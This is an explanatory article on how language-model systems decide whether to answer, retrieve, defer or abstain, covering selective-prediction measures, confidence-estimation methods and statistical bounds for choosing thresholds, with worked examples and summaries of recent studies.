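# How language models decide to answer, retrieve, defer or abstain

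## The four choices and the idea of selective prediction

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words come next, based on patterns in a vast body of writing. It nearly always produces an answer when asked a question, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones. Anyone who builds a question-answering system on such a model therefore has to decide when the system should answer at once, look something up first, hand the question to a stronger model, or decline to answer. Selective prediction is the part of machine learning that studies when a predictor should answer at all. Its two basic measures are the share of questions that get an answer and the share of those answers that are wrong, and both can be used to compare all four choices.

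### Four actions, and a fifth that looks similar

Suppose someone asks a language model, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" In *direct answering*, the model replies from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. In *retrieval*, the system fetches documents or search results, perhaps the leaflet that comes with the tablets, and the model uses them to answer. *Deferral* passes the question to another decision maker, usually a stronger and more expensive model, but possibly a person such as a pharmacist. *Abstention* means declining to answer because the answer would probably be wrong or because the question has no answer. Abstaining could be reasonable here because the person has not named the tablets.

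*Refusal* means declining a request because it is harmful or against policy, even if the model could answer it correctly. A system would be refusing if it declined to tell the same person how to forge a prescription. The literature often treats refusal and abstention as the same thing. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer and lists three grounds for it: the question may be unanswerable, the model may lack confidence, or the exchange may conflict with human values. In the survey's formal definition, each ground gets a score between 0 and 1, and the system declines outright if any score is 0. A chatbot needs all three checks, but combining them is awkward for measurement, because a better estimate of whether an answer is right won't fix an overly strict policy. Here, "abstention" covers the first two grounds and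 "refusal" the third.

The first model gives no answer whether it defers or abstains, but after a deferral the user still receives one, and if it is wrong the error counts against the system as a whole. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked models to choose, before writing anything, between solving a problem themselves and delegating it to a stronger system. They found that models tend to overestimate their competence and attempt problems they cannot solve, so a system that relies on its model to make this choice will lean towards direct answering.

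### A model that answers and a selector that releases

The standard formalism splits the predictor in two. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a pair (f, g). The model f takes a question x and produces an answer f(x). The selector g looks at the same question and returns 1 or 0. If g(x) = 1 the system releases the answer; if g(x) = 0 the user gets "don't know". Two quantities then describe the pair:

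coverage: φ(f, g) = E[g(x)]

selective risk: R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(f, g)

E is the average over the questions the system will receive, y is the correct answer, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a finite test, coverage is the number of questions answered divided by the number asked, and selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given.

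The denominator of selective risk is the number of questions answered, not the number received. If a system receives 100 questions, answers 50 and gets 5 of them wrong, its selective risk is 10%, although only 5% of the people who asked received a wrong answer. A system that abstains from every question makes no errors. Neither selective risk nor coverage, the share of questions answered, means much without the other, and a comparison of two systems is fair only if both have the same coverage.

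In practice, the selector is nearly always a cut-off. The system computes a *confidence score*, which is any number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right, and releases the answer if the score reaches a *threshold*. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. The definitions come from work on image and text classifiers, but they apply directly to language models. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair and two measures for language models on multiple-choice questions.

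### Ten answers and a curve

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Sorted from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Lowering the confidence threshold releases them one at a time, in that order.

| Coverage | Latest answer released | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0 |
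| 30% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | right | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | wrong | 1 | 1/5 = 20% |
| 60% | right | 1 | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| 70% | right | 1 | 1/7 ≈ 14% |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 2/8 = 25% |
| 90% | right | 2 | 2/9 ≈ 22% |
| 100% | wrong | 3 | 3/10 = 30% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the *risk–coverage curve*. Each point on it corresponds to a threshold that the system's owner could choose. The curve rises overall but not steadily. Risk jumps to 20% with the fifth answer, then falls because the next two answers are right. An owner who accepts a risk of up to 15% could therefore release seven answers, but not five or six.

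A single number for the whole curve makes confidence scores easier to compare. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed the area under the curve, or AURC, computed as the average selective risk over all thresholds. The ten answers have an AURC of 0.128, and lower is better. A score unrelated to correctness would average 0.30, the model's overall error rate. Even a perfect ranking would have an AURC above zero, because the average includes thresholds at which the model gives some or all of the three wrong answers. With those three at the bottom of the ranking, the AURC would be 0.065. Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder the excess AURC, which here is about 0.063.

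Without that subtraction, a more accurate model can have a lower AURC even when its confidence score sorts answers less well. The same paper gives a real example of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network mislabeled about 29% of the images when it had to label all of them, and about 6% of the half it was most confident about. A perfect ranking would have brought the risk to zero at 71% coverage. AURC still has a weakness as a guide to deployment because it averages over coverages at which nobody would run the system.

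### When an answer is worth giving

A curve lists the available trades without settling which to take. For that someone has to say how bad a wrong answer is. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost λ points, and an abstention earn nothing. If the chance that the answer is right is p, then answering earns on average

p · 1 − (1 − p) · λ

and this beats the zero for abstaining exactly when p(1 + λ) > λ, that is, when

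p > λ / (1 + λ).

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, λ is 3 and the system should answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.75. At λ = 9 the threshold is 0.9. At λ = 0 the threshold is 0 and every guess is worth making, as on a test that counts only right answers. For the ten answers above, with λ = 3, releasing all of them scores 7 − 9 = −2, releasing the first seven scores 3, and releasing the first four scores 4.

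The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, in two papers that Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's version rejects a character when the probability of the most likely reading is below 1 − t, where t is the penalty for a rejection, rescaled so that the penalty is 0 for a correct reading and 1 for an error. The points above give t = 1/(1 + λ), which makes the two rules the same. The threshold applies to each answer separately, so most released answers have probabilities well above it. If the probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.75 keeps selective risk at or below 25%, and usually well below.

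Often nobody can assign a value to λ. Geifman and El-Yaniv, for example, ask what the "cost" of disengaging a self-driving system's autopilot would be. The alternative is to fix the largest acceptable selective risk and then answer as many questions as that limit allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents this "bounded-improvement" formulation alongside Chow's cost-based one. Both lead to a threshold in ordinary cases, but Chow's requires the system's owner to set a penalty for errors, while the other requires a limit on them. The threshold also changes when the system can fall back on a second model or a search engine, because declining to answer directly is then no longer worth zero.

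### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

Chow's rule requires a real probability, p, while the risk–coverage curve depends only on the order in which confidence scores rank the answers. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the curve unchanged but make a threshold of 0.75 meaningless. Ranking answers well and giving accurate probabilities are therefore two separate ways a confidence score can be good.

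The first is ranking. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ten answers, seven right and three wrong, form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.81. The second is *calibration*, how closely stated probabilities match how often answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct.

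A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help choose which answers to withhold because they are all the same. For the reverse case, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) considers two answers, one right and one wrong. If the right one gets, say, 0.99 and the wrong one 0.95, the ranking is perfect, but the scores are far too high because only half the answers are right.

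Bad calibration is easier to repair than bad ranking. A developer with some answers marked right or wrong can fit a curve that turns raw scores into calibrated probabilities. But a correction that keeps the answers in the same order does not change the AUROC or the excess AURC, as Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*. Grimbly tested seven models on school and university questions in English and in 16 African languages. When answers were ranked by the probability the model gave its chosen option, the AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model had to keep to its English error rate, it could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on average, and recalibration reduced the calibration error without raising that share. Part of the shortfall comes from much lower accuracy in those languages, but a perfect ranking of the same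 answers would have let the models answer far more questions at the same error rate.

A strict error limit can discard many right answers unless the model's confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones very reliably. Yona and colleagues collected published results on factual questions and found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it dropped below 5% only at 0.95 or more. These exact percentages are specific to the simulated scores, because two sets of scores with the same AUROC can differ in how well they rank the most confident answers, which are the ones a strict limit keeps. Losses of this size are still plausible. In the ten-answer example, with an AUROC of 0.81, getting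 the risk down to zero means discarding three of the seven right answers.

Much of the research therefore focuses on ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, uses AUROC because the confidence that models state in words is often on the wrong scale, even when it ranks answers informatively.

### From printed characters to deferral

Chow's first paper, published in 1957 when Chow was at the Burroughs Corporation, was about reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Smudged print made some errors unavoidable, so Chow let the machine reject a character and derived the rule that minimises expected loss. The rule could weight mistakes differently, since reading a four as an asterisk might matter less than reading it as a nine. The second paper, from 1970, worked out how errors fall as rejections rise.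 The first rejections remove the most errors, and each further reduction in errors requires rejecting more characters that the machine would have read correctly. Chow also proved that, for the optimal rule, an operator can compute the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any readings. The proof assumes that the machine's probabilities are the true ones.

Forty years later El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and asked what trade-offs are achievable when the true probabilities are unknown. They studied the extreme case in which the learner must never be wrong. A learner with a finite list of candidate rules, one of them correct, makes no errors if it answers only when all the rules that fit the training data agree. The share of cases it must reject falls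 roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With an infinite list this decrease is no longer guaranteed, and in bad cases the learner must reject everything. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep networks, using the network's highest class probability as the confidence score. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the network answered for almost 60% of the images, and they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the true label was missing from its top five guesses for at most 2% of the images it answered.

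This line of work gave little attention to what happens to a rejected case. Chow mentions only "rescan or manual inspection". Madras and colleagues (2018) introduced *learning to defer*, in which they trained a model to account for the next decision maker's accuracy and biases, so that it could keep a doubtful case if the human would do worse. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treated "defer" as one more label for the model to choose and found a training objective that, given enough data, leads to the best division of labour between model and human.

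### What language adds

Chow's machine chose from a short list of characters, and a classifier can assign a probability to each item on such a list. The sentences a language model could write can't be listed this way. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) study selective prediction for image captions in *Leveraging Data to Say No*. They point out that calibrated probabilities are often impossible to obtain when output is unbounded, and that several different captions may suit the same picture. If a model could phrase an answer in five ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when their combined probability is high. Errors are also harder to identify. Sarkar and colleagues had to set a cut-off for similarity to a reference caption before they could count anything as an error, so the accuracy of a measured selective risk depends on how well the answers are marked.

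Some questions have no right answer. Wen and colleagues list ambiguous or incomplete questions and questions about things nobody could know. For these, p is zero and abstaining is correct at any positive λ, so high coverage is no longer desirable. A model's confidence is a poor guide to such cases, because a model can be very confident in its answer to a question based on a mistake. The ibuprofen question is a milder case, where a good reply would be to ask which tablets the person takes.

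Yona and colleagues argue that models should give uncertain answers rather than withhold them, and should hedge each one to match their actual doubt about it. This would keep many of the right answers that a strict threshold discards. Hedging helps only if the hedges vary with the doubt, which is the ranking problem again, and an evaluator must still decide whether to count a hedged error as an error.

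Retrieval departs furthest from the original theory because it changes f as well as g. A character reader that rescans a cheque only sees the same ink again, but a system that searches can find a fact its model never learned. Yona and colleagues see a model's uncertainty as the signal for when to search and how much to trust the results. Suppose the person has now named the tablets, and the model has a 60% chance of being right on its own and a 90% chance with the leaflet. With λ = 3, answering directly scores −0.6 on average, abstaining scores 0, and looking it up scores 0.6 minus the penalty for searching.

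## How a system estimates whether its answer is right

The last example assumed the 60%, but a real system has to estimate it. Nothing in a language model measures correctness directly. A developer can instead measure how probable the model's words were, how the model responds to a question about its own answer, how much its answers vary when it tries again, and its internal activity.

Developers often have to choose an estimation method based on their access to the model rather than on how well the method works. Many companies sell their models through an interface that returns text, sometimes with the probability of each *token* (a word or piece of a word), but not the model's internal activity.

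| Confidence score | What the system needs | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Almost none |
| P(True) | Probability of one further token | One short call to the model |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one short call |
| Sampling agreement | Text only | Several more answers, often 5 to 50 |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, or token probabilities in one version | Several more answers and a model that compares their meanings |
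| Hidden-state probe | Internal activity, and answers marked right or wrong to train on | Almost none after training |

### The probability of the words

A model writes an answer one token at a time and gives each token a probability, given the question and the tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Programs usually add logarithms instead:

log p(answer) = Σ log p(token j | question, earlier tokens)

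An answer's total probability depends on its length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35. *Length normalisation* divides the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, which brings both answers back to 0.9 when converted to a probability. But it can also hide a single improbable token. If nine tokens in a ten-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and one, perhaps the year, has 0.3, the product is 0.27 but the normalised score is 0.88.

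Some systems therefore use only the probability of the least likely token, which is 0.3 in this example. Yang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to predict which maths problems the model could solve. The method scored 0.76 on macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy scored 0.75, so generating four more answers helped very little.

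All these versions still give an answer a lower score if it can be phrased in many ways. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists this fault alongside the length bias.

### Asking the model to check its answer

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts the question and the proposed answer back in front of the same model and asks whether the answer is true or false. The system doesn't wait for a written verdict. It reads the probabilities of the two possible next tokens and computes

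P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

The hope is that a model can recognise a mistake that it couldn't avoid making. In May 2026 Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested when this is worth the extra call. Five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from two sets. ARC-Challenge contains hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt people into popular misconceptions. Each model picked the option with the highest length-normalised probability and then judged its own pick. Phalod compared P(True) with that normalised probability and with the summed version, which needs no second call. These are the AUROCs:

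| Model | ARC: normalised | ARC: P(True) | ARC: summed | TruthfulQA: normalised | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

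On the science questions, the P(True) check greatly helped three models. When at most 10% of its answers were allowed to be wrong, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46% of the questions using P(True), 33% using summed probability and under 1% using normalised probability. On TruthfulQA, P(True) never beat summed probability, and TinyLlama's score of 0.36 was worse than chance. The prompt's wording also mattered on TruthfulQA, where presenting the task as an audit raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 0.55 to 0.62.

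Phalod tentatively suggests that rechecking an answer can catch a reasoning error but not a false belief, because the model still has that belief when it checks. The experiment can't establish this because the two question sets also differ in other ways. Low ability also explains some of the failures. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model got only 28% of the science questions right, little better than guessing, and a model that can't answer a question has little basis for checking its answer.

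Much of the apparent gain also comes from a weak baseline. Normalised probability was close to useless on ARC, and summed probability had the higher AUROC in eight of the ten pairings of model and question set. The comparison is imperfect because the summed score sometimes selects a different option, and Phalod scored it on the options it selected. This may explain why P(True) ranked Phi-2's science answers better, yet summed probability had the lower AURC, 0.23 against 0.28.

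### Confidence in words

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the model the question and its full answer and asks for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). This works with any model that returns text, but the scores tend to be too high.

Two models can be equally miscalibrated but differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compared five models on questions about tables. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, and its accuracy was 76%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence averaged 89%, and its accuracy was 66%. Their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, was nearly the same, at 0.234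 and 0.235. But GPT-4o's AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.52, barely above chance. Gemini's was 0.81, so only Gemini's confidence scores were worth recalibrating.

Newer models have improved unevenly. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07, compared with 0.34 for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had the lowest error. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated nearly all its answers between 90 and 100. In the test's easier condition, its confidence in that range averaged 98.5, but only 83% of those answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

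Models have some ability to rank problems by how likely they are to solve them, even when the problems are at the limit of what they can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the rest, and its stated chances predicted which ones it would settle with an AUROC of 0.71. That is respectable, given that the selection had already excluded every problem the model gave itself less than an even chance of settling.

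One explanation for the overconfidence is that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects its willingness to commit to an answer, rather than evidence that the answer is right. Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that token probabilities did track correctness in those experiments once calibrated. Altering a model's internal activity along the direction tied to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained. If this explanation is right, a system that abstains when stated confidence is low is largely following the model's existing tendency to answer or abstain.

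Stated numbers also cluster on a few round values, which leaves many answers tied. When token probabilities are available, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reduces this clustering with little extra computation by averaging over the digits the model might have written. For example, if the model writes 95 but the first digit had a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8, the average first digit is 8.6 and the score becomes 10 × 8.6 + 5 = 91. On Qwen3-32B, this removed nearly all the clustering and did about as well as sampling the stated number repeatedly. AUROC rose by only 0.9 percentage points over the plain number, so the finer scores were only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

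### Agreement and semantic entropy

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so asking again can produce a different answer. *Sampling agreement* is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. Counting matches works well when answers are numbers or letters, but sentences must first be grouped by meaning.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a second, smaller model to judge whether one statement follows from another. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other. The score is the entropy of the group sizes, and a higher score means more doubt.

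Suppose a system asks which British city was a European City of Culture in 1990 and samples ten answers. Seven of them mean Glasgow, two mean Edinburgh and one means York. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

H would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10, about 2.30, if they all differed. Sampling agreement is 0.7 here, and it would stay at 0.7 whether the other three answers all meant Edinburgh or named three different cities. Semantic entropy would be 0.61 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. It also depends on how the system groups the answers. If the seven Glasgow answers came in four phrasings, used three, two, one and one times, and the system counted each phrasing separately, H would rise to 1.70 even though the answers' meanings were the same.

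This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers. Two related scores, Deg and EigV, use the similarity between each pair of answers instead of sorting the answers into separate groups. Deg uses the average similarity, which is 0.54 in this example if pairs with the same meaning count as 1 and all others as 0. EigV estimates the number of distinct meanings, here 3. All of these scores work best for short answers, because two long answers that agree on the main point usually differ in some detail, so neither follows from the other.

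Sampling multiple answers takes a lot of compute, but a system can stop once the answers agree. Ding (2026) simulated such a rule in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* and found that it used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

### Errors that repeat

The calculation of H doesn't depend on which answer is right. Glasgow is correct, but H would still be 0.80 if seven answers had meant York. If all ten had meant York, H would be 0, the same as if all ten had meant Glasgow. Sampling can expose an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. When a model has learned a falsehood, or a habit leads it to the same wrong option every time, more samples just repeat the mistake.

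*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. As models grew larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. The paper also tested whether confidence scores could separate each kind of error from right answers. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones. The second figure follows almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors all have an entropy near zero and no right answer can score much lower.

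The other scores also fell, although they had no such built-in handicap. Token probability dropped from 0.82 to 0.63, P(True) from 0.76 to 0.63, and a probe on the model's hidden states from 0.92 to 0.79. Adding the hidden states of a second model that had read the same answer raised the probe's figure from 0.79 to 0.87.

Ding's audit shows that a system that trusts agreement between samples can accept many wrong answers, because a model can make the same error consistently. The audit used 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, 50 per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini, prompted to reason step by step, was wrong in 28% of its high-agreement cases. These are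 2025 models, but a small check on newer ones, with 48 questions and ten samples each, also found errors despite high agreement. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 20%. Some of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the options, since when Ding shuffled them, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases.

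A second model may help catch repeated errors mostly because it can sometimes answer questions that the first gets wrong. When it can't, its agreement is weak evidence that the first model's answer is right. Two studies counted different errors, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how much a second model helps. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the larger Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly, and found that only 9.6% were also self-consistent errors of Llama. Ding looked only at questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed, and found that they chose the same wrong option 67% of the time, where chance would give 31%. There were just 15 such questions.

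### Probes on hidden states

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called the *hidden state*. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from this list whether the answer is right. It is usually a logistic regression, p = σ(w · h + b), where p is the estimated probability that the answer is right, h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

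A probe can run before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting from the prompt's last token whether a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, so part of such a result can come from something trivial. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), probes had a lower calibration error after the answer than before it.

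*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares probes with stated confidence in two models that reason in writing before they answer. Xi and colleagues trained each probe on 10,000 trivia questions, using the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. The probes did better in all 24 comparisons (two models, four sets of factual questions and three measures). For Qwen3-14B, on a set of questions about named entities that the probe had not trained on, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.81, while the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.91. Xi and colleagues then trained the model to state the probe's numbers itself. This reduced its ECE on unfamiliar question sets from 0.54 to 0.11, and getting the estimate no longer required access to the model's hidden states.

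These probes detected which questions the model could answer much better than which of its answers was right. Among several answers to the same question, the AUROC was only about 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score did no better than a majority vote. The probes are therefore good enough for deciding whether to answer, but not for picking an answer. They also transfer unreliably. When Xi and colleagues moved from trivia to competition mathematics, the ranking remained reliable but the probabilities did not, and *Not One Belief* cites earlier work in which probes generalised poorly across datasets.

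### Combining entropy with a probe

A probe doesn't depend on variation between samples, so it may catch the repeated errors that semantic entropy misses. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues combined the two methods in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (March 2026), using four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three sets, covering general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medical exams (MedicalQA). The team computed semantic entropy from ten samples per question, trained a probe to predict correctness from the prompt alone, and merged the two scores with a logistic regression.

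On trivia, the better single score depended on the model. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral (0.82 against 0.75). The probe did better for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied at 0.75 for Gemma. Entropy did worse for Qwen because many of its answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of exactly zero. If 12% of those answers are wrong, no entropy threshold can bring selective risk, the error rate on the questions the system answers, below 12%. The probe gave those answers a range of scores, often rating the wrong ones as riskier.

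Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps, which holds for the scores that take little compute. Adding the probe to average token probability lowered the excess AURC in nine of the twelve pairings of model and question set. Against full semantic entropy, the combination did better in seven of the twelve, and the results varied by model. It did better on all three question sets for Qwen and Gemma, one for Ministral and none for Llama. It made Ministral's results on medical questions much worse, raising the excess AURC from 0.16 to 0.27. Each test set had only 150 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. The models also got only 17% to 23% of the medical questions right, which left the probe few right answers to learn from.

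### Which scores lead

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 21 scores on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. For answers without written reasoning, it averaged seven measures over the small models. Deg and EigV ranked highest, followed by summed token probability and then the methods that ask the model for a judgement, including P(True) and stated confidence. The AUROCs behind this ranking vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. HumanEval, in the last column, is a set of 164 programming problems.

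| Score | Qwen3-4B, trivia | Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | Qwen3-4B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, summed | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Token probability, normalised | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Deg | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

P(True) was the best of 16 scores for Qwen on trivia questions but no better than chance for Llama on the same questions. For Qwen's code, agreement between samples did not help predict whether an answer was right, perhaps because the method for comparing meanings was built for sentences and two correct programs can look quite different. BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's own assessment of its answer, was the best score for Qwen's code, at 0.76.

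For factual questions and small open models, agreement-based scores are the safest choice when there is no training data. Where marked answers exist, a probe is a strong alternative that takes much less computation. There is less evidence on the largest commercial models, because outsiders cannot probe them and most of the recent tests cover only stated confidence or agreement. The ranking of the scores can reverse between two small models on the same trivia questions, so it is unlikely to carry over to a large one. To choose a score, a developer has to mark a few hundred of the system's own answers and compare the scores on those.

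## Choosing a threshold and guaranteeing an error rate

Developers can use the same marked answers to set the threshold. If they pick one by hand, they can't know what error rate will follow. For example, requiring a stated confidence of 90% would have released at least 95% of GPT-4o's answers to the questions about tables, and roughly a quarter of those were wrong.

A better rule is to measure errors on held-out questions and take the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate meets the target, but this doesn't guarantee that the error rate on new questions will meet it. Phillips and colleagues tune their thresholds on held-out data and say they offer no formal guarantee for the resulting risk. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use the rule as a baseline and warn that it can exceed the error limit when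 the held-out set is small. A threshold's observed error rate can be low by chance, and choosing the most permissive threshold that passes tends to select thresholds for which this happened.

### Putting a bound on the error rate

The remedy is to require evidence that the true error rate, not just the observed one, is below the target. This takes four steps.

1. Hold out questions with known answers that played no part in training the model or tuning the score. Run the system on them and record each answer's score and whether it was right.
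2. List the candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, count the answers released, n, and the wrong answers among them, k.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate at each threshold.
4. Keep the threshold that releases the most answers while its bound is at or below the target.

The usual choice in step 3 is the exact bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the error rate U at which a result as good as the observed one would have only a small chance, δ, of occurring:

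P(Binomial(n, U) ≤ k) = δ

U is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which statistical software can compute. With δ = 5%, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most U.

Suppose that 300 held-out answers pass a threshold and 9 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, below the target of 5%. But if the true rate were 5%, nine or fewer errors would occur about 6.5% of the time, which is too often to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The upper confidence bound on the error rate is 5.2%, so the threshold fails. With eight errors, the bound would be 4.8% and the threshold would pass.

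Here is the whole procedure on 1,000 invented held-out questions, with a target of 5%:

| Threshold | Answers released | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% bound | Bound corrected for four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| 0.90 | 220 | 5 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.70 | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.0% |

A developer would choose 0.70 based on the observed rate and answer 40% of the questions, but would choose 0.90 based on the 95% bound and answer only 22%. The last column is needed because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low grows with the number of thresholds tried. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by that number. With four thresholds, each bound has to hold with 98.75% confidence, and only the strictest threshold still qualifies. With 20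 thresholds, the bound for 9 errors in 300 would rise to 6.9%, and no more than 5 errors would be acceptable.

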